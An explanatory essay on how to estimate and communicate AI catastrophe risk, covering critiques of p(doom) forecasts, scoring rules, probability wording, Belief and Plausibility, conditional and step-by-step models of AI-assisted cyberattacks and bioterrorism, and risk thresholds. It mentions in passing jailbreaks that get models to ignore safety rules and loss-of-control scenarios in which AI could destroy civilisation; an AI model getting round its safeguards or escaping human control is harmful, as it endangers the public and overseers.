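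Critics also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and the forecasting community overlaps with groups that worry about extinction. These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show how large the bias is.

### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no forecaster can build a track record on very unlikely events, the kind of record that might let people trust a forecast without an explanation. Their argument uses two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G never reports less than 1%.

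G would be a terrible adviser on extinction because G would report a one-in-a-million risk as 1%, ten thousand times too high. How many forecasts would it take for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better than G?

The example works best with the logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score. The penalty is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The event in this example has a true chance of 0.1%.

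| | F says 0.1% | G says 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty if it doesn't happen | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Penalty if it happens | 6.9 | 4.6 |
| Average penalty | 0.008 | 0.015 |

F does better on average, but only one event in 100 has a true chance below 1%, and the two forecasters follow the same rule for all the others. Over all events, F's average advantage is therefore tiny, on the order of 0.01², or 0.0001 per forecast. Luck affects the scores much more. Individual scores have a variance of about 0.1, so an average over *N* forecasts has a random error of about √(0.1/*N*):

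| Number of forecasts | Random error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.003 |
| 1 million | 0.0003 |
| 100 million | 0.00003 |

The random error becomes clearly smaller than F's advantage only at around 100 million forecasts. With the Brier score, the advantage is on the order of 0.01³, or one in a million, and the number of forecasts needed rises to about a trillion. These rough figures leave out constant factors, which raise the 100 million to about two billion.

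For comparison, EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

The 100 million figure depends on the awkward assumption that F and G forecast different events, so that luck on ordinary questions hides the difference on rare ones. If both answer the same questions, their scores on the ordinary ones are identical and cancel out. If every question also concerns an event with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand forecasts are enough. A simpler case shows why. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events should expect about five of them to happen. If none does, 1% was almost certainly too high,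 because a true chance of 1% would leave only a 0.7% chance of seeing none.

Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the systematic overestimation of rare risks "simply empirically undetectable". A tournament made up entirely of unlikely events could detect it for risks of around 1%. Distinguishing one in 10,000 from one in a million would take far more questions, and even then the results couldn't show that skill at forecasting those events carries over to extinction.

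They also worry about scoring. The logarithmic score penalizes a probability that is too low much more than one that is too high, and the penalty for saying 0% about something that happens is infinite. They think uncertain forecasters will therefore choose the high end of their range. Strictly, the score rewards reporting the average of the range. If a forecaster thinks that 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% are equally plausible, the average is about 3.4%, far above the middle value of 0.1%. This isn't obviously a fault. Friedman and Zeckhauser wanted Obama to average the bin Laden estimates in the same way, and someone weighing costs against benefits needs the average. But nearly all of that 3.4% comes from the 10% possibility.

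### Who has to be convinced

Even an accurate forecast might not satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor, because they also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, for anyone to download and change. Companies and researchers who benefit from open models would have to give them up because of a risk they may not believe in, and nobody could show them how the estimate came about. Florida's homeowners were in a better position, since a state commission had inspected the hurricane models used to set their premiums.

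A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, enough to justify almost any restriction, while a 0.01% chance means 800,000. In the tournament, the upper quartile of AI experts gave probabilities at least a hundred times higher than the lower quartile of superforecasters, so a government can't determine from this evidence which calculation to use.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They add that restrictions are likely to increase existential risk.

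### Three replies

The first commenter on their essay asks whether uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. The commenter accepts that policies should be helpful if the risk is negligible, but wants them to be helpful if it is high as well. The commenter grants the essay's arguments about reference classes, theories and scoring, and disputes only the step from "we don't know" to "don't restrict".

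Narayanan and Kapoor answer in a footnote that the burden of proof falls more heavily on people calling for restrictions, because they want to limit freedom. That is a respectable principle for a government deciding whether to ban something, but it is less convincing when doing nothing also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it. Someone who believes Evan Hubinger can reasonably reject letting companies carry on. The principle also doesn't support Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions would increase the risk, which is a forecast and needs evidence like any other.

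Supporters of forecasting also argue that a government that refuses to state a probability still acts on an implicit one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. On costs alone, the rule is worth having if that chance is above 0.2%, since half of 0.2% of $10 trillion is $10 billion. A government that rejects the rule is acting as if the chance were lower, unless it doubts that the rule would work or has some other objection. Narayanan and Kapoor come close to implying a number themselves when they describe Lina Khan's 15% as about a thousand times higher than an estimate they would call "techno-optimist", which would put that estimate at about 0.015%.

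This reply answers the claim that policymakers can do without subjective probabilities. It also makes disagreement easier to locate, because a company that thinks the true figure is zero would have to say which part of the calculation it rejects. But it doesn't make any particular probability better founded, or show how an official could justify 0.2% to that company.

The remaining reply, to the claim that nobody can measure the relevant skill, is that forecasters can build a record on shorter-term questions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this. They favour forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, and agree that someone who predicts these well will probably do so again.

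The Forecasting Research Institute already asks its panel questions whose answers can be checked within a few years. In its 2026 survey on major risks, it asked how much money Americans will report losing to cybercrime. For 2026, the median expert expected $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, compared with nearly $21 billion in 2025. Experts also thought that if AI causes a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, there is a one-in-four chance that it will happen by 2031.

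Forecasting questions are hard to write well. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. Narayanan and Kapoor give a more serious example from the forecasting site Metaculus, where over 1,300 forecasters gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that forecast but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity as performance on graduate exams in maths, physics and computer science.

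The tournament's results are the main reason for caution about this reply. Forecasters' short-term accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on extinction, so a good record has not yet helped anyone choose between those views. That might change when the 2030 questions resolve. For now, scoring can identify people who predict AI progress or its ordinary harms well, and governments could use their forecasts on those subjects.

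### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan in November 2026

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor set out their broader view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without being separate, superintelligent agents. In November 2026, they and Rishi Bommasani launched a research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change.

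Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two camps. One expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, a belief they attribute to many AI company leaders and even to some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI down. The other treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide useful time, but they oppose making the status quo a goal in itself.

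They sum up their position in four theses, none of which contains a probability of catastrophe. They want a broad set of defences, with alignment as only one part, and think society's resilience is the most neglected part. This is close to the 2024 advice to prefer policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. Better protection for power grids, for instance, would help against an attack by an AI system, a criminal or a foreign army, so both a sceptic of AI risk and a researcher worried about it could support it.

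They also want evidence on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Most tests of this use tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI has improved rapidly on these. Kapoor and colleagues plan to give AI agents long, open-ended research projects too. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers written by leading agents. The researchers intend to repeat the tests with newer models. Doing so could give governments an early warning without requiring anyone to agree on a p(doom).

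Resilience reduces the need for a probability estimate but doesn't remove it. A government can strengthen its power grid without deciding whether the risk from AI is 3% or 0.38%, but it still has to decide how much to spend. And resilience helps only if people survive, so it is a weaker answer to someone who expects AI to kill everyone.

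## Ways of expressing AI risk estimates, compared

Advisers can express the risk to an official setting an AI safety budget with a word, a number, a range, a statement about the evidence or a calculation in several steps. Researchers have tested some of these formats on readers, but others are still only proposals.

### Words and printed ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, publishes a table with its reports that gives a numerical range for each probability phrase. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) examined how well this works. With the table available, British and Australian readers saw eight sentences from an IPCC report and gave their best numerical estimate of what each phrase meant. Only 27% of the British estimates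 and 25% of the Australian ones fell within the official ranges.

Ho and colleagues then used answers from American readers to find ranges closer to the way people use the words.

| Phrase | IPCC's range | Range based on readers' usage |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | above 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | above 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | below 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | below 10% | 0–15% |

When they applied these ranges to the British and Australian answers, the share that fell within the right range rose to between 40% and 50%. Part of the gain is automatic because the new "very likely" range is wider, covering 25 percentage points instead of 10.

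European drug labels have a similar problem. The official guideline defines a "common" side effect as one that affects between 1% and 10% of patients, but Ho and colleagues cite research showing that people interpret the guideline's terms differently from how it defines them.

A table built from analysts' own usage matched how other analysts read probability phrases better than official tables did. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts how well each of 11 percentages, from 0% to 100%, could stand in for each phrase, and turned the answers into ranges. They then tested the ranges on 27 British analysts, whose readings matched them 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the official American ranges and 56% for those of Britain's Defence Intelligence.

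This method doesn't distinguish well between the small probabilities of rare disasters. On average, the Canadian analysts thought 23% was the best match for "remote chance", so a table that follows ordinary usage needs wide ranges for its lowest phrases. In the climate version, "very unlikely" covers everything from 0% to 15%. Both the 0.38% chance of extinction that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament and the 3% that AI experts gave would be called "very unlikely".

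*Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) found an even wider gap among 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets. British intelligence uses "remote chance" for a probability of about 2.5%. The median Dutch reading was 30%, and individual readings ranged from 5% to 65%. The participants took "highly unlikely" to mean 10%, so many of them had the two lowest phrases in the wrong order. They were reading English as a foreign language without the official table in front of them, but allied governments share intelligence under the same conditions.

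The same experiment also tested shades of grey, which American officials have considered using, and lines of different thickness. Neither conveyed the probabilities better than words. About one participant in five assumed that a darker line meant a lower probability.

Ho and colleagues recommend putting the number beside the phrase, as in "very likely, between 90% and 95%". Readers then don't have to look up or remember a table of what each phrase means, and when the evidence is good, the writer can give a narrower range than the table does.

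### Ranges and trust

Some advisers worry that readers will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 with 5,780 people in five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website. Readers saw figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those shown the statement noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only a little, and mostly when the statement was in words rather than numbers.

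That is a good reason to prefer "between 1% and 5%" to "about 3%, though this is uncertain". But the experiments covered measured facts with fairly narrow ranges. A reader told that the chance of a catastrophe is between 0.1% and 20% might reasonably conclude that the expert doesn't know.

Readers also need to know what the ends of a range represent. A range of 1% to 10% could describe one person's uncertainty or the spread of opinion on a panel, and the most likely value may be anywhere within it. Someone planning for bad cases may care most about the upper end.

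### Probability with a statement of confidence

Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser divide confidence in an estimate into three parts: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion and responsiveness to new information. A range alone doesn't convey all three. Responsiveness matters most to someone who can delay a decision. Suppose a regulator will block an AI model if the chance that it causes a disaster is above 1%, and the current estimate is 0.8%. If six more months of testing could only move the estimate to between 0.7% and 0.9%, the tests can't change the decision and aren't worth the delay. If the tests instead have about a one-in-five chance of raising the estimate to 4%, and otherwise lower it to 0.1%, the average is still 0.8%, but the tests might well prevent a bad decision.

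American analysts often describe their confidence with the single word "moderate", which would not distinguish these cases. Stating all three parts takes longer, and officials unfamiliar with them may need help seeing which one matters for the decision.

### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, CSET researcher Andrew Lohn (2026) proposes separating what experts know from what they don't. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die. Someone who has seen only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank, has to estimate the chance of rolling a star.

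- At least one face in six has a star, so the evidence supports a star to the extent of 1/6, or 17%. Lohn calls this Belief.
- Two faces are certainly blank, so at most four can have stars. That gives 4/6, or 67%, which is the Plausibility.
- A third of the faces seen so far have stars, so 1/3, or 33%, is a reasonable probability.

The gap between 17% and 67% comes entirely from the die's hidden faces. If someone revealed them, all three numbers would become the same.

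Lohn represents an expert's view of AI catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C / (C + N), which omits ignorance. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the "concerned" group began with a median probability of 25%. An expert with no ignorance could give that figure (C = 0.25, N = 0.75), and so could one who is mostly ignorant (C = 0.05, N = 0.15, I = 0.80).

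| [C, N, I] | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

Two experts may both put the chance of AI catastrophe at 25%. One thinks the matter is well understood. The other has almost no evidence, and the little there is happens to split one to three, so a single new piece of evidence could change the second expert's estimate a lot.

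The formula can also be misleading. It gives a probability of 100% when an expert has some evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, as in [0.25, 0, 0.75], even though the expert lacks three quarters of the information they would need.

The distinction could help officials identify what the two groups disagree about. Lohn shows that the concerned group's 25% and the sceptics' 0.1% are mathematically compatible with the same Belief, 0.05%. If both groups held that Belief, they would agree about the evidence for a catastrophe but disagree about how much evidence there is against it, and a government could fund research on that question. However, nobody asked the participants the questions that would settle whether their Beliefs match, and Lohn thinks their arguments point to a real difference.

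To get these numbers, an official needs to ask only two extra questions, how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These questions are useful even if the official never calculates anything with the answers.

The calculations are harder to defend. Lohn takes two experts, one 15% certain of a catastrophe and the other 20% certain, and combines their views in several ways.

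| What the rest of each expert's view means | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | either rule | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's rule | 3% | 32% |

In the last two rows, the conflict between the experts is 0.29 (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2). Dempster's rule discards that conflict and scales up what remains, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence, but AI researchers who read the same papers do not. Lohn offers another method for shared evidence and accepts that having several methods with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming.

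Lohn also does not say how to use these numbers to make a decision. The $10 billion safety rule, for example, is worth having only if the chance of a catastrophe is above 0.2%. For the expert with almost no evidence, Belief is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%, so an official would reject the rule based on Belief but adopt it based on Plausibility.

Choosing a point between the two would hardly help the official, because moving about a thousandth of the way from Belief to Plausibility is enough to pass 0.2%, so almost any degree of caution leads to the same answer. This approach would also justify nearly any precaution against any danger that nobody has ruled out. Belief and Plausibility are therefore better for finding out what experts don't know than for choosing a policy. Lohn agrees that accuracy is not the main purpose, and wants officials to keep asking for probabilities as well.

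### Estimates that depend on a policy

A conditional estimate gives the probability of a disaster if a stated assumption holds. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills over 100,000 people. The table gives their median answers.

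| Assumption | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with two kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

One safeguard is for AI companies to keep the public from downloading their models and to protect the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. The other is a law that requires companies selling synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

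An official can use the last two rows to estimate what the safeguards are worth. The safeguards lower the annual risk by 0.85 percentage points, and each epidemic would kill at least 100,000 people, so they save at least 850 lives a year on average. At $8.75 million per life, a figure based on one the US government uses, those lives are worth over $7 billion a year. An official could not tell from an overall probability of 1.25% whether the safeguards were worth anything. The calculation is rough because it treats the difference between two medians as if it were one person's estimate.

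Conditional estimates also show when to change one's mind. Most of the experts thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. Anyone who accepted the table should then have either raised their estimate from 0.3% towards 1.5%, without waiting for another survey, or said that the test measures less than they had thought.

### Building an estimate from steps

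Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, break down the damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each of nine kinds of attack they estimate four things and multiply them:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In a made-up example, 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage, for a total of $100 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by half, the total becomes about five times as large (1.5⁴), although no single increase looks dramatic.

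Murray and colleagues linked these factors to tests of AI models' hacking skills. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each factor would change if AI could solve a given test problem. They gave a best guess and a range, discussed their answers and then revised them. Modelling one scenario can take 50 such estimates from each expert, so for the other scenarios the researchers had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make the estimates in the roles of five different specialists.

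In the ransomware scenario, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the humans' figure for how much AI increased the total risk could be more than ten times the AI's. *Scalable Delphi* (2026), which also tests AI panels against human ones, notes that suitable comparisons are scarce, partly because a fair test needs expert estimates that came out after the AI was trained.

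In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 increased the risk. In the other two, it appeared to reduce the risk, partly because the simulated experts had replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow ones, which lowers the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, applies a similar method to attacks by one to five people that cause an epidemic killing more than 10,000. The model has six inputs, including how many people have the skills, how many of those would try, and how often an attack would become an epidemic. Righetti then asks what would change if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus such as influenza and helped them plan an attack.

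| | Without this help | With it, and no new safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| People able to do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Chance of such an epidemic in a year | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02–1.4% | 0.15–13% |
| Average deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The number of capable people rises elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti thinks graduates are much less likely to try than trained biologists. Over two years, the period Britain's risk register uses for malicious acts, the chance would rise from 0.3% to 2%, which is one band higher.

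The model also shows how its inputs interact. If more graduates succeed in the laboratory but no more of them want to attack, average deaths stay below 10,000 a year. If both numbers rise far enough, average deaths exceed 100,000. A company that tests only whether its AI can teach laboratory skills would not learn whether more people want to attack.

### Has the guess only moved?

Critics can object that such models replace a guess about the chance of an epidemic with a guess about how many people would try to cause one. Righetti has extremely little evidence for that number. Estimates based on how many people hold extreme beliefs that might motivate an attempt start at 0.00002 attempts a year per million people. Some forecasters in a survey gave 100 per million for biologists with doctorates, which is five million times as high. Righetti chose 0.3 per million for that group, partly by comparison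 with the rate of attempts to assassinate American presidents.

Multiplication can also enlarge errors. If each of Murray and colleagues' four factors is double its true value, the product is 16 times too high.

Righetti replies that a simple model at least makes the assumptions explicit. A reader who rejects the comparison with assassins can enter another number in an online version of the model, which recalculates the result. Six specialists and five superforecasters did this, and their median estimate of the risk with AI's help was 0.6% a year, against Righetti's 1.0%. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, which may have pulled their answers closer to Righetti's. Some of them gave ranges for the same input that did not overlap.

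Murray and colleagues make a similar case for publishing their numbers, since experts can then find exactly where they disagree. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) add in the companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, that outsiders can check parts of a model. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage stays flat, some part of the model is wrong. One of their models predicts that each ransomware gang will launch many more attacks of a certain type once AI can solve a particular set of test problems, and security firms should be able to see whether that happens.

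This reply is convincing for cyberattacks, which happen every day. It is weaker for epidemics, where researchers can test laboratory skills but can't observe most of the people who considered an attack and gave up. Righetti points out that security agencies may have private records that would help.

For loss of control, even the list of steps is in dispute. Murray and colleagues believe their method would work there, but have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores the ways AI might destroy civilisation, but explains that the scores can't be converted into a probability without an explicit model and supporting evidence.

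The objection is right that the number rests on guesses, but this is less damaging than it sounds. A guess about one input is easier to challenge, and sometimes to replace with data, than a guess about the overall risk.

### Numerical limits on AI risk

If analysts can estimate a risk, regulators can set a risk threshold, a level above which an activity must stop, change or be justified. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Britain's nuclear regulator regards a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

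AI companies mostly set limits on a model's capabilities rather than on the probability of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) draws on other industries to examine limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. A company could use such limits to decide directly whether to release a model, or only to help set its capability limits. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) gives the example of a 10% annual limit on the chance that a large language model helps someone damage critical infrastructure.

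That limit is looser than it may sound, since a constant 10% chance each year means a 65% chance over a decade. It also doesn't specify whether the 10% applies to each model, each company or the whole industry. If five companies each had a separate 10% allowance, the chance that at least one of their models led to such damage would be 41% a year.

The framework also states that regulators, rather than companies, set the aviation limit, and that no AI developer had explicitly set its own. Later that year, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 4% on setting a risk tolerance because terms such as "severe harm" and "acceptable" were undefined.

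The numbers that do appear in company policies measure other things. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) lists several:

- Magic's limit was a tenfold fall in the cost of an attack.
- Meta's referred to software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find.
- An early OpenAI draft used a doubling of an attacker's productivity, which the company later removed.
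- xAI defined catastrophic misuse as over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

For biological risks, AI companies often use the phrase "meaningful uplift", meaning significant help to an attacker, rather than a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that the phrase identifies the right worry but is too vague to enforce consistently.

Many developers now judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to a baseline. They choose different baselines, and the choice can hide a large cumulative increase in risk. If the baseline is the models already on sale, ten successive releases that each raise the risk by 10% will together raise it by 159%.

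*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes using expected harm, the probability multiplied by the damage, so that outsiders can compare companies and eventually enforce a limit. But it finds the evidence on biological risks too thin to set a numerical limit. An estimate with a range like Righetti's, from 0.15% to 13%, could not show whether a company had complied with a legal maximum of 1% a year. A regulator would also have to decide which point in the range counts, and the company would argue for a low one.

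### The same estimate in each format

The table expresses Righetti's 1.0% estimate in each format. This figure is the yearly chance that a lone attacker or small group causes an epidemic with over 10,000 deaths, if AI gives the help described above and nobody adds safeguards. Righetti did not estimate Belief or Plausibility, so that row uses an invented pair of values consistent with 1%.

| Format | The estimate | What a reader could do with it |
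|---|---|---|
| Word | "a remote chance" | Conclude that it probably won't happen this year, but perhaps take it to mean 30% |
| Word and range | "a remote chance (1–5%)" | Rule out 30%, but not tell 1% from 5% |
| Single number | 1% a year | Work out that it is nearly 10% over a decade, and compare it with other dangers |
| Number and range | 1% a year, probably between 0.15% and 13% | Check whether the decision would be different at either end |
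| Number and confidence | 1% a year; few past cases; reviewers' median was 0.6%; secret records of foiled plots could change it | Ask the security agencies before deciding |
| Belief and Plausibility | 0.1% and 90% | See how little evidence there is, but not what to do about it |
| Conditional | 0.15% a year without AI's help, 1% with it | Calculate that blocking this help completely would save about 12,000 lives a year on average |
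| Steps | 981,000 capable people, very few of whom would try; a 20% chance that an attack becomes an epidemic; about 2.5 million deaths if it does | Replace any number that seems wrong and recalculate |

The lower rows take longer to read, and a minister may have time for only one line. Even then, "a remote chance, about 1% a year" is only four words longer than "a remote chance", and nobody could take it to mean 30%.
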